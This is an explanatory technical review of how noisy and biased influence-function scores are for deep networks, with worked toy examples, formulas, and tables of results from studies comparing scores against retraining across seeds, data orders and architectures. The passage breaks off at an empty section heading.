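# Noise in influence-function scores for deep networks, and whether retraining is needed to make them reliable

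## Influence functions and where their randomness comes from

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one example were missing from its training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea to robust statistics, where people wanted to know how far a single outlier could shift a regression line. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to deep learning. For each pair of a training example and a test example (the query), the method computes an influence score, which estimates how much the training example raises or lowers the model's loss on the query. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled data, detect poisoned examples and trace a model's outputs to the training data behind them.

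Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) write in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that influence scores are often "highly noisy in practice", so users typically have to retrain the model several times to get reasonable results. They argue that this can undermine the computational efficiency that makes the method attractive. They propose tracing a single training run instead.

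The four studies cited for the noise measured different things. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared scores with the results of retraining while varying the network's depth, width and regularisation. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) trained the same network repeatedly and checked whether the scores agreed with each other. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) split the gap between scores and retraining into five parts. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of Basu's tests up to 50 times and raised doubts about the validation procedure. Only K and Søgaard directly compared scores from different training runs. The other three studied error, which may or may not come from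 noise.

Wang and colleagues support the need to retrain by citing *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*. In that paper, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe large gains from averaging scores over tens of independently trained models, then look for ways to avoid training that many. Averaging removes only noise, so the case for retraining depends on how much of the error is noise.

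### Leave-one-out retraining

Influence scores are supposed to estimate the leave-one-out effect of a training example. This is the change in loss on a query when a model is trained without that example instead of on all n examples. If the loss goes up, the example was helping.

The randomness in training a neural network comes from the initial weights, the order of the data, dropout (which switches off random units) and small hardware effects. A number called the seed fixes most of it. If the model is retrained without an example and with a new seed, the difference in loss reflects both the missing example and the new seed. K and Søgaard therefore use the same initial weights for both training runs. The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* (2026) also keeps the data order and minibatches the same within each pair of runs, then averages over 50 seeds.

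Using the same seed to train with and without an example makes the comparison less noisy, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note that changing the seed alone can change an example's influence significantly. *Under the Influence* (2026) likewise describes leave-one-out retraining as highly sensitive to randomness in training. An attribution method could therefore target either an example's effect in a particular run, with initial weights and data order held fixed, or its expected influence, which is the average effect over many possible runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) identifies expected influence as what conventional attribution methods predict.

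### The influence formula

Write z₁ to zₙ for the training examples, w for the model's weights and L(z, w) for the loss on example z. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Koh and Liang ask how those weights would move if one example z counted slightly more than the rest. Give z a small extra weight ε:

w(ε) minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, w) + ε L(z, w)

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

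(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, w(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, w(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The sum becomes H · dw/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The other term becomes ∇L(z, w). Rearranging,

dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

and the chain rule carries the effect over to the loss on a query q:

dL(q, w)/dε = −∇L(q, w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

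Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the query's loss is (1/n) ∇L(q, w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w). The training gradient, ∇L(z, w), measures the example's pull on the weights. The inverse curvature matrix, H⁻¹, converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss has less curvature. The test gradient, ∇L(q, w), converts the change in the weights into a change in loss.

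The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that it has a single minimum, and that training reached it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain why modern networks break these conditions. A large network usually has many equally good minima, in which case H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before it converges, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting, and away from a minimum H can have negative eigenvalues (directions in which the loss curves downwards). The formula also uses only the final weights, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, two copies of the same text get the same score even if one occurs early in training and the other late.

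### An error that no restart will reveal

For example, a model with one parameter w, trained on the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 under the squared loss (w − x)², learns their mean, 4. At w = 4, the gradient for the example 10 is 2(4 − 10) = −12 and the curvature is 2, so dw/dε = 6. Removing 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, which gives a predicted change of −1.5, from 4 to 2.5, while retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

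The formula's estimate falls short by 0.5 because it divides by the curvature of all four examples, although removing the 10 also removes a quarter of that curvature. Dividing by the remaining 1.5 instead of 2 gives a shift of exactly −2. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a classical formula for logistic regression that has this kind of correction in its denominator. In large datasets the correction matters little for a typical example. For a mean, the uncorrected prediction is (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with a thousand examples it is 0.1% too small.

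This loss has one minimum, at 4, and gradient descent with a sensible step size reaches it from any starting point, so every restart gives the same score. The prediction is still off by 0.5, so identical scores across restarts don't show that the scores are reliable.

### How restarts come to disagree

Keep the same data and change the model so that its prediction is w² instead of w. The loss on an example is now (w² − x)², and the average loss has two equally good minima, at w = 2 and w = −2. Gradient descent with small steps ends at 2 from a positive start and at −2 from a negative one. Let the loss on the query be (w − 3)², which differs between the two solutions. Working through the formula again for the removal of 10 gives:

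| Starting point | Trained w | w after retraining without 10 | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 1.41 | +0.75 | +1.51 |
| Negative | −2 | −1.41 | −3.75 | −5.51 |
| Average | | | −1.50 | −2.00 |

The example 10 looks helpful from a positive start and harmful from a negative one. Both scores have the right sign for the run that produced them. They disagree because the two runs produced different models, and the example affects each model differently. If half of all starts are positive, the expected influence is −2.00, which is not close to the influence in any single run.

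Leave-one-out retraining has the same problem, but worse. If the first training run starts at a positive number and the retraining without 10 starts at a negative one, the query's loss rises by about 18.5, almost entirely because the starting point changed.

Bae and colleagues note that networks with more weights than training examples have many global optima, and that the details of the optimisation determine where training ends up. Different starting weights can lead to very different models with about the same loss, and Basu and colleagues list this among the reasons for poor influence estimates.

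### Randomness inside the estimator

Computing influence scores can add randomness beyond that from training. The Hessian H has one row and one column for every weight, so for a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p weights. In practice everyone approximates this calculation, and several of the approximations use random sampling.

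Koh and Liang use a recursion called LiSSA, which never builds H. It starts from the query's gradient and repeatedly multiplies by the curvature of a randomly drawn training example. After enough steps, the result approaches the product of H⁻¹ and the gradient. In a test with logistic regression on the MNIST handwritten digits, they averaged ten repeats of 5,000 steps and got accurate scores. One repeat gave noisier scores that still identified the most influential examples. For larger networks, the recursion can take thousands of steps.

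EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used to reach language models of up to 52 billion parameters, replaces the recursion with a compact description of the curvature. It treats each layer of the network separately and assumes that the layer's incoming activations are independent of the gradients at its output, so the layer's curvature can be written as a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of about a million entries each replace one with a trillion. EK-FAC then finds the main directions of this product and remeasures the curvature along each one, which corrects part of the error. These estimates use gradients for labels sampled from the model's own output distribution, and the sampling adds some randomness.

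TRAK, a method from Park and colleagues, uses a random projection to compress each gradient from millions of entries to a short vector. Different projections give slightly different scores.

Drawing more samples or using a larger projection reduces this kind of noise with fairly little compute, because the model doesn't need to be retrained. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) groups random projections, sampling in EK-FAC and the randomness of the scored model under a single term, "attribution method noise". That suits the paper's purpose, which is to evaluate methods, but it hides a difference that matters when compute is limited. Training a new model takes far more computation than sampling new labels for an existing one.

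### Damping, and the difference between noise and bias

The formula fails when H has no inverse or has negative eigenvalues. Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation of H that has no negative eigenvalues under the usual loss functions. They then add a small constant λ, called the damping, to the diagonal of G, which makes G + λI invertible. Bae and colleagues show that damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, so the scores describe a model that is partly constrained to stay near them.

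In the example of the mean, a damping of 1 raises the curvature from 2 to 3 and shrinks the predicted shift from −1.5 to −1, so the estimate is 3 when the truth is 2. Researchers have not agreed on a value for λ. On the same small dataset of iris flowers, Basu and colleagues added 0.001 for a network without weight decay, while Epifano and colleagues used 0.01. K and Søgaard found that small changes in damping changed their scores a lot.

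Damping, the linear approximation, the independence assumptions in EK-FAC and stopping LiSSA too early all have effects that are not random, so they do not average out. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain that random minibatches add variance to LiSSA, while EK-FAC's error is fixed once the approximation is computed. They also argue that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. However, their analysis assumes that the true curvature matrix has the same main directions as its approximation, which leaves out much of the possible error.

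Noise, then, is the variation in a score when only random choices change. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many random choices. With m independently trained models, noise of variance σ² and a bias of b, the expected squared error of the averaged score is

σ²/m + b²

In the example with two minima, the scores +0.75 and −3.75 each lie 2.25 from their average, so σ² is about 5.1. The average, −1.50, differs from the expected influence by 0.5, so b² is 0.25. Averaging over two models halves the variance term. With twenty models the two terms are about equal, and training more models reduces the error very little.

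### Correlation and the linear datamodeling score

Studies of influence functions mostly report correlations. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the numbers' ranks. The lists 1, 2, 3, 10 and 1, 2, 3, 4 have a Spearman correlation of 1, because their order is identical, and a Pearson correlation of 0.89. Basu and colleagues often prefer Spearman because most users want the influential examples in the right order.

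Both measures ignore scale, so they can't detect a bias that shrinks every prediction by the same factor. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the formula underestimates the shift by a quarter whichever number one removes, yet the predicted and true shifts have a correlation of exactly 1. This bias hardly matters for finding mislabelled data, but it matters a good deal for estimating how much a loss would change.

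Correlating scores with leave-one-out effects has a practical drawback: in a large dataset one example changes very little, and the randomness of training can easily drown the effect. Park and colleagues therefore proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which works with large groups of examples:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it (half, for instance).
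2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and recorded outputs across the subsets, and average it over many queries.

Current practice is to train several models per subset, commonly five, and average their outputs, because the target of the LDS is the expected output. Vary and colleagues calculate how much the remaining noise lowers the LDS. If r is the variance of the training noise divided by the variance of the real differences between subsets, then with R trainings per subset, noise reduces the Pearson version of the LDS by a factor of √(1 + r/R). For a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, they estimate that r is 3.43 for the median query. At that ratio, perfect influence scores would get an LDS of only about 0.77 with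 five trainings per subset, and about 0.48 with one. On two language datasets, r was 0.19 and 0.39, so noise lowers the LDS by less than 4% with five trainings. A low LDS on CIFAR-10 therefore partly reflects noise in the retrained models, as well as any fault in the scores.

### What one score costs and what retraining costs

Koh and Liang's method takes on the order of np + rtp operations to score all n training examples against one query, where t is the number of steps in the recursion and r here is the number of repeats. They got accurate results with rt about the same size as n, which is roughly two passes over the training data, one for the inverse curvature and one for the training gradients.

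Leave-one-out retraining needs one full training per example, and MNIST has 55,000 training examples in their set-up. If one training takes ten passes over the data, that comes to 550,000 passes, more than 100,000 times as many as the influence computation needs. Averaging over ten models requires nine additional trainings and ten rounds of scoring, or about 110 passes. That is about 55 times as many as scoring a single model, so by this estimate Wang and colleagues are right that an ensemble gives up much of the saving. But it is still only 1/5,000 of the passes needed for leave-one-out retraining.

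Scoring takes more compute relative to training for large language models, which often see each piece of text only once. Computing a gradient for every training example then takes about as much compute as training the model did, as Wang and colleagues point out for a related gradient-based method. Training and scoring one model therefore takes about twice the compute of training it alone, and an ensemble of ten takes about twenty times as much. Retraining for every example is infeasible at that size and takes a lot of compute even for small models. The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* used GPT2-small with only 1,024 training sequences and checked just 50 of them, but it still took 2,550 training runs because each of its 50 seeds required one full model and 50 reduced ones.

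## How well influence scores match retraining

Retraining from scratch takes so much compute that most tests of influence functions use a shortcut. Koh and Liang deleted one example and continued training from the weights they already had. Their small network had 2,616 weights and had been trained for 500,000 steps on a tenth of the MNIST digits. For one misclassified digit, they deleted each of the 100 most influential training examples in turn, training for another 30,000 steps each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

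Researchers call this shortcut "retraining from the optimum", although the network often hasn't reached an optimum. Koh and Liang's network had not converged, and another 500,000 steps lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

### What further training should do

Take two copies of a trained network and continue training both, one with all n examples and the other without example z. Let d be the gap between their weights along one direction, where the loss has curvature h and the example has gradient g. With a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent changes the gap from d to

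(1 − ηh) d + ηg/n

If h is positive and η is small, the gap settles at g/(nh), the shift the influence formula predicts. How long this takes depends on the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.001, 7,500 steps cover more than 99.9% of the distance where the curvature is 1, but only 7% where it is 0.01. Scores can therefore disagree with retraining because the retraining was too short.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raises the curvature of the loss by the same amount in every direction. It should therefore make influence scores match retraining more closely.

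### From Iris to ImageNet

Basu and colleagues ran the first broad test. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because it allowed them to use a network small enough to compute and invert its full curvature matrix. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, using all the data at every step, and picked the test flower with the highest loss. Then they removed each of the top 16.6% of training examples in turn (25 flowers at most) and retrained from the optimum for 7,500 steps.

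For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the drop was considerable by eight layers. Basu and colleagues attribute this drop partly to curvature, which rose with depth. Stronger weight decay reduced the curvature of deep networks, and in one example, increasing the decay from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

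Randomness doesn't cause the differences between the scores and the reference values in this experiment. Every retraining starts from the same trained weights, there is no data order to shuffle, and the inverse is computed exactly, without sampling. The fall to 0.508 must come from the formula, the damping or the length of the retraining. But because the seed is fixed, the experiment can't show whether another network trained on the same flower data would give the same scores.

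Basu and colleagues also computed the Iris scores with LiSSA instead of the exact inverse. The correlations were only slightly lower, though the drop was larger in deeper networks. LiSSA may do much worse in large networks. Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, measured how closely several methods solve the equation behind the scores. At their largest scale, about 20 million weights, LiSSA had a relative error of 0.777. An answer of zero would have an error of 1.

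Basu and colleagues checked influence scores for more test digits on Koh and Liang's small MNIST network. With weight decay, the Spearman correlation between the scores and retraining results for the 100 most influential examples ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test digit. The correlation was much lower for 100 examples around the 30th percentile of scores. Without weight decay, the scores agreed poorly with retraining for both groups.

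The experiments on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets used the 40 most influential training examples and retrained each network for 6% of the original number of steps. They used two test images for each network, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the networks, ordered roughly from shallow to deep and trained with weight decay unless stated otherwise.

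| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

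Deeper networks generally did worse. Weight decay helped on Iris, but on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks had higher correlations without it. Basu and colleagues suggest that each architecture may need its own weight-decay setting. For the highest-loss image, the same networks did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The researchers attribute this to MNIST being so easy that the networks have far more capacity than they need.

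Influence scores matched retraining less well on harder datasets. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the Spearman correlation over several test images was 0.11, compared with 0.78 for the small MNIST network in a similar test. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet50 and picked two test images at random. They removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and retrained for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training. All the correlations were below 0.15.

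On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues also doubted the reference values, which varied a lot between retrainings. To check whether the network had finished training, they trained it for two more epochs with no images removed. The loss fell by 0.679 from 2.634 on one test image, a kit fox, and rose by 0.066 from 0.081 on the other, a gila monster. They note that such changes can outweigh the effect of removing one image. This is only a problem if the changes differ between retrainings, because a shift that is the same in all of them does not affect a correlation. They did not measure how much of the change was common to all the retrainings. They suggest removing groups of images instead of single images.

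### Repeating the Iris experiment 50 times

Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times to see how much the results depend on the initial weights. They found that neither width nor depth significantly affected the correlation, and attributed the earlier finding to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

Sampling error alone could account for much of the width result. With 25 examples, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.82 runs from about 0.63 to 0.92, and the interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.21 to 0.78. However, Basu and colleagues saw the correlation fall consistently as they widened the network. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) cites a theoretical analysis of two-layer networks by Zhang and Zhang, in which influence functions instead became more accurate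 with width.

The evidence on depth is weaker than 50 repeats would suggest, because Epifano and colleagues changed the experiment to compute scores from only the last layer's weights and retrain only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a logistic regression, so its loss is convex and has no separate minima. Every hidden layer in the depth experiment had five units, so the last layer was the same size at every depth. If depth makes scores less reliable through the other layers, this experiment would probably not detect the effect.

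The two groups agree that weight decay makes influence scores more accurate on Iris. The gap between 0.97 and 0.508 is too large for sampling error to explain, and Epifano and colleagues also got more accurate scores from regularised networks. Without weight decay, they improved the scores by averaging the network's weights over the later part of a training run. Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, gave the most accurate scores.

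None of this helped on larger problems. Epifano and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each, and tested the 40 most influential examples. Influence scores correlated significantly with retraining results only for the small network on MNIST, and the correlation fell sharply as the number of weights grew. They describe this as consistent with the earlier results, but Basu and colleagues had reported correlations on CIFAR-10 of 0.69 for LeNet and 0.63 for VGG13. Computing scores from the last layer alone may partly explain the difference.

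Iris and MNIST also differ in size, so comparing results on them does not isolate the effect of network size. Epifano and colleagues point out that each example has a weight of 1/150 in the average loss for Iris but only 1/60,000 for MNIST. The correlation can therefore be lower for MNIST even if the scores are no less accurate.

### Is the validation procedure at fault?

Epifano and colleagues conclude that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility of influence functions, for reasons involving the Spearman correlation and retraining.

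Two networks both have a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between predicted and true changes in loss. For the Iris network, the predicted changes closely follow the true ones except in scale. For a network with 128 hidden units trained on MNIST, many of the predicted changes are far too large or too small. Rank correlation doesn't detect these errors, which makes the scores look better than they are, so it can't be the reason scores for large networks look so bad.

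Their argument about retraining could explain it. They retrained the same two networks from the optimum and tracked the test loss. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. If so, the reference values come from a different solution than the one used to compute the scores.

The jumps in test loss are weak evidence that the network moved to another minimum, since training on small batches can disturb the loss without such a move. The MNIST network also appears to be the small network that gave the only significant correlation between scores and retraining among the larger problems, so its scores matched retraining fairly well despite the jumps. Epifano and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine exactly where or why the procedure fails.

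*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) gives a better explanation. In the update for the gap d, a negative curvature h makes the factor 1 − ηh larger than 1, so the gap grows. The most negative curvature in the paper's ResNet experiments was about −5. At a learning rate η of 0.01, the gap in that direction would grow by 5% at every step, or about 17,000-fold in 200 steps if the curvature stayed the same. No first-order formula can predict the result of retraining for that many steps.

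Schioppa and colleagues tested this on the language model BERT and on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They kept the batch order and dropout the same in every run, so the runs differed only in the weight of the chosen training examples. The models' parameters still moved apart exponentially. In a second experiment, they reduced the weight of 32 training examples one at a time and recorded the loss on 16 test examples after every step. For BERT, the influence scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, but then the correlation quickly dropped to around zero and stayed there. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and also faded.

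The length of retraining affects the result, and Schioppa and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy step by step. Basu and colleagues retrained for 7,500 steps on Iris, 30,000 steps on small MNIST, 6% of the original training on the full datasets, and two epochs on ImageNet. These choices may explain some of the differences between their results across datasets.

Retraining from scratch is not an obvious remedy, and studies disagree on whether further training of the existing network can replace it. Basu and colleagues found that the two procedures led to similar weights and similar correlations, which they took as support for using further training as a shortcut. Wei and colleagues got a very different result on two small regression datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Influence scores agreed to some extent with further training but were almost uncorrelated with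 retraining from scratch. A network retrained from scratch can settle in a different minimum, as in the earlier example with minima at 2 and −2, so the shortcut may be safe for some networks and badly misleading for others.

### Why a low correlation does not identify its cause

A low correlation can come from bias in the scores, noise in the scores or noise in the reference values, and you can't tell which from its size alone. If the scores are perfect but the noise in the reference values has three times the variance of the real effects, the Pearson correlation will be about 0.5. It will also be about 0.5 if the reference values are perfect and the scores have that much noise, or if the scores instead have a fixed error with the same variance that is unrelated to the real effects. Averaging would reduce the noise but not the fixed error.

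With 40 examples, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, and with 100 it runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. Most differences between neighbouring networks in the table are smaller than this uncertainty. The intervals assume a random sample, but the researchers chose the examples with the highest scores. This tends to favour examples with large effects, which stand out from the noise, as well as examples whose scores are too high by mistake.

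The same problem affects the 30th-percentile examples on small MNIST. Basu and colleagues note that these examples' scores varied less than those of the top 100. When the real effects are close together, a small error can change their order, so the correlation can fall even if the typical error is no larger.

To separate the causes, researchers have to vary one source of randomness at a time. Wei and colleagues did this for the reference values. They started from the same trained network each time and continued training it with and without each of 50 or 100 examples, using 100 different data orders. To correct for incomplete convergence, they subtracted the average change over all the runs with the same data order. The experiment took about 1,000 GPU-hours for BERT alone.

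Averaging over more data orders brought the reference values closer to the scores in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. Some of the disagreement in tests with a single retraining is therefore noise in the reference values. But even after averaging over 100 data orders, agreement was far from complete, and it was much lower for CIFAR-10 and a dataset of film reviews than for tables of numbers. For the film reviews, almost all the reference values were close to zero, with one or two large ones at either end, so a few examples largely determined the measured agreement.

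The remaining disagreement is mostly error in the scores for that particular network. Wei and colleagues scored only one trained network per dataset, so their experiment doesn't show how much averaging scores over networks trained with different seeds would reduce this error.

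## How much scores change from one training run to the next

To measure how much scores depend on the training run, K and Søgaard trained the same small convolutional network several times. It learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 1,000 MNIST images for training and 200 for testing. They repeated the experiment with the letters A and B from CoMNIST, a similar dataset, using about 800 training images. Both tasks are easy, and the networks were 95% to 100% accurate.

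In each experiment, K and Søgaard changed one thing (the initial weights, the order of the training data or the batch size) and kept the rest fixed. They trained four networks, which made six pairs. For each pair and each test image, they scored all the training images under both networks, measured how well the two lists of scores agreed, and averaged the results. The developer chooses the batch size, so its effect isn't noise in the strict sense.

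### Two simpler scores

K and Søgaard compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining and with several scores that need less computation. Grad-Dot is the dot product of the training and test gradients:

Grad-Dot(z, q) = ∇L(z, w)ᵀ ∇L(q, w)

This is the influence formula without the inverse curvature matrix and the factor 1/n. It is large and positive when a gradient step on the training example z would also lower the loss on the query q. Grad-Cos divides the same product by the lengths of the two gradients:

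Grad-Cos(z, q) = ∇L(z, w)ᵀ ∇L(q, w) / (‖∇L(z, w)‖ ‖∇L(q, w)‖)

Only the angle between the gradients remains, so every score lies between −1 and 1.

Most users care about the top of the list, so K and Søgaard also measured overlap, the share of one network's top 10% of training images that are also in the other network's top 10%. Two random rankings would overlap by 10% on average.

| What changed | Score | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | MNIST, overlap | CoMNIST, Pearson | CoMNIST, overlap |
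|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Leave-one-out | 0.043 | 0.037 | 19% | 0.008 | 12% |
| Initial weights | Influence function | 0.023 | 0.014 | 26% | 0.000 | 27% |
| Initial weights | Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.664 | 59% | 0.617 | 63% |
| Initial weights | Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.867 | 55% | 0.963 | 35% |
| Data order | Leave-one-out | 0.112 | 0.046 | 17% | 0.004 | 10% |
| Data order | Influence function | 0.071 | 0.066 | 33% | 0.005 | 32% |
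| Data order | Grad-Dot | 0.933 | 0.774 | 82% | 0.645 | 75% |
| Data order | Grad-Cos | 0.976 | 0.956 | 71% | 0.931 | 50% |
| Batch size | Leave-one-out | 0.147 | 0.116 | 27% | 0.014 | 13% |
| Batch size | Influence function | 0.011 | 0.010 | 30% | 0.010 | 29% |
| Batch size | Grad-Dot | 0.901 | 0.704 | 76% | 0.676 | 71% |
| Batch size | Grad-Cos | 0.972 | 0.951 | 72% | 0.968 | 43% |

Influence scores from two networks trained from different initial weights had a correlation of almost zero. Keeping the initial weights the same and changing only the data order barely raised the correlation for influence functions, but raised it from 0.782 to 0.933 for Grad-Dot on MNIST.

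### Why influence functions did so much worse than Grad-Dot

The two scores differ only in the inverse curvature matrix, so the matrix is the likely source of the extra instability. K and Søgaard added damping λ to the exact Hessian and inverted it, so in a direction with curvature h, the formula divides by h + λ. If λ is 0.01 and the curvature is −0.009 in one network and −0.011 in the other, the formula divides by 0.001 in the first and by −0.001 in the second. The same dot product of gradients is then multiplied by 1,000 in one network and by −1,000 in the other. Dividing by numbers this close to zero would also explain why small changes in damping changed their scores so much.

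Methods that use the Gauss-Newton matrix, such as EK-FAC, can't flip signs in this way, so a more careful implementation may give a correlation much higher than 0.023.

Sign flips could also explain why the top 10% of images under two networks overlapped by 26%, well above the 10% expected by chance, even though the correlation was close to zero. The same images may tend to get large scores in both networks, but often with opposite signs. A low average correlation can also result from strong positive and strong negative correlations that cancel, and K and Søgaard give only averages over test images and pairs of networks.

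Leave-one-out retraining doesn't use the Hessian, so its instability must have another cause. Most images of a zero are interchangeable, and removing one of 1,000 hardly affects the network. Schioppa and colleagues found that small differences between two training runs can also grow quickly. K and Søgaard describe a case in which two similar examples hold a decision boundary in place. Removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both moves the boundary a lot. In a neural network, which of several similar examples matters most could easily depend on the training run.

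K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining is a poor gold standard for neural networks, and that researchers should estimate expected influence by averaging over several networks.

### A test for every pair of images

A correlation summarizes a whole list of scores, so it can't show whether particular scores are reliable. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) examined each pair of training and test images separately. They treated the pair's score as a random variable that depends on the training run, and asked whether the average effect was large compared with the noise.

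They used very small datasets to keep the amount of computation manageable. MNIST3 contains three of the ten digits, with 150 training and 900 test images, or 135,000 training-test pairs. Their CIFAR-10 sample has 500 training and 500 test images, or 250,000 pairs. The main network had two convolutional layers. They trained it ten times and saved the weights after each of the last five epochs, which gave 50 models. They then repeated this with each training image left out in turn, which took another 5,000 training runs on CIFAR-10.

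For each pair of images, they calculated the change in test loss between every model trained with the image and every model trained without it. If m is the mean of these differences, s² their variance and T the number of models on each side, the test statistic is, up to its sign,

t = m / √(s²/T²)

The p-value is the probability of getting a mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean if the true mean were zero. A high p-value means that noise could explain the apparent effect. Nguyen and colleagues ran similar tests on influence scores, Grad-Dot scores and Grad-Cos scores, and averaged the p-values over all pairs of images.

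| Dataset | What changed | Leave-one-out | Influence function | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST3 | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST3 | Batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

The paper's other tables give higher values for the last row, including 0.623 for leave-one-out and 0.535 for influence functions. With either set of values, the p-values were lower when all runs started from the same weights and only batch composition varied. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the initial weights cause more variation than batch composition does.

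Fixing the initial weights made influence scores on MNIST3 far more consistent but had made little difference in K and Søgaard's experiment, perhaps because the two groups computed the scores differently. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, influence functions and Grad-Dot were strongly correlated, apart from the sign, and had nearly the same p-values. This would be expected if the damping was large compared with the curvature, because the inverse matrix would then multiply every direction by about the same number. Their results for influence functions may therefore apply mainly to Grad-Dot.

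### Larger models and larger datasets

Nguyen and colleagues report that scores get noisier as models get more complex. With leave-one-out retraining on MNIST3, the mean p-value was 0.025 for the network with two convolutional layers, 0.370 for the one with three, and 0.786 for a pretrained vision transformer. They fine-tuned the transformer with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, here about 600,000.

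However, the appendix lists the result for three layers under varied initial weights and the other two results under varied batches. When the initial weights were varied for both convolutional networks, adding the third layer raised the mean p-value only from 0.331 to 0.370 on MNIST3 and lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 0.692 to 0.687. So the convolutional networks provide almost no evidence that complexity matters.

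The increase for the transformer is much larger, and it also appears for influence functions, where the mean p-value rose from 0.000 to 0.369. But the transformer differs from the small network in architecture and pretraining as well as size. A pretrained model may depend less on any one of 150 images, and a smaller effect raises the p-value even when the noise stays the same.

The results show no clear trend with dataset size. On MNIST3 with varied initial weights, the mean p-value for influence functions rose from 0.111 with 30 training images to 0.469 with 120, then fell to about 0.35 with 150 or 180. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.607 with 100 images to 0.450 with 200, then rose to 0.575 with 500. For a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, the mean p-value was 0.464 for influence functions and 0.761 for leave-one-out retraining, based on a sample of 1,000 pairs. Nguyen and colleagues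 suggest that noise first rises with dataset size and then falls, but they write in their appendix that they see no connection between the two, which fits the numbers better.

### Ten trainings do not make 2,500 samples

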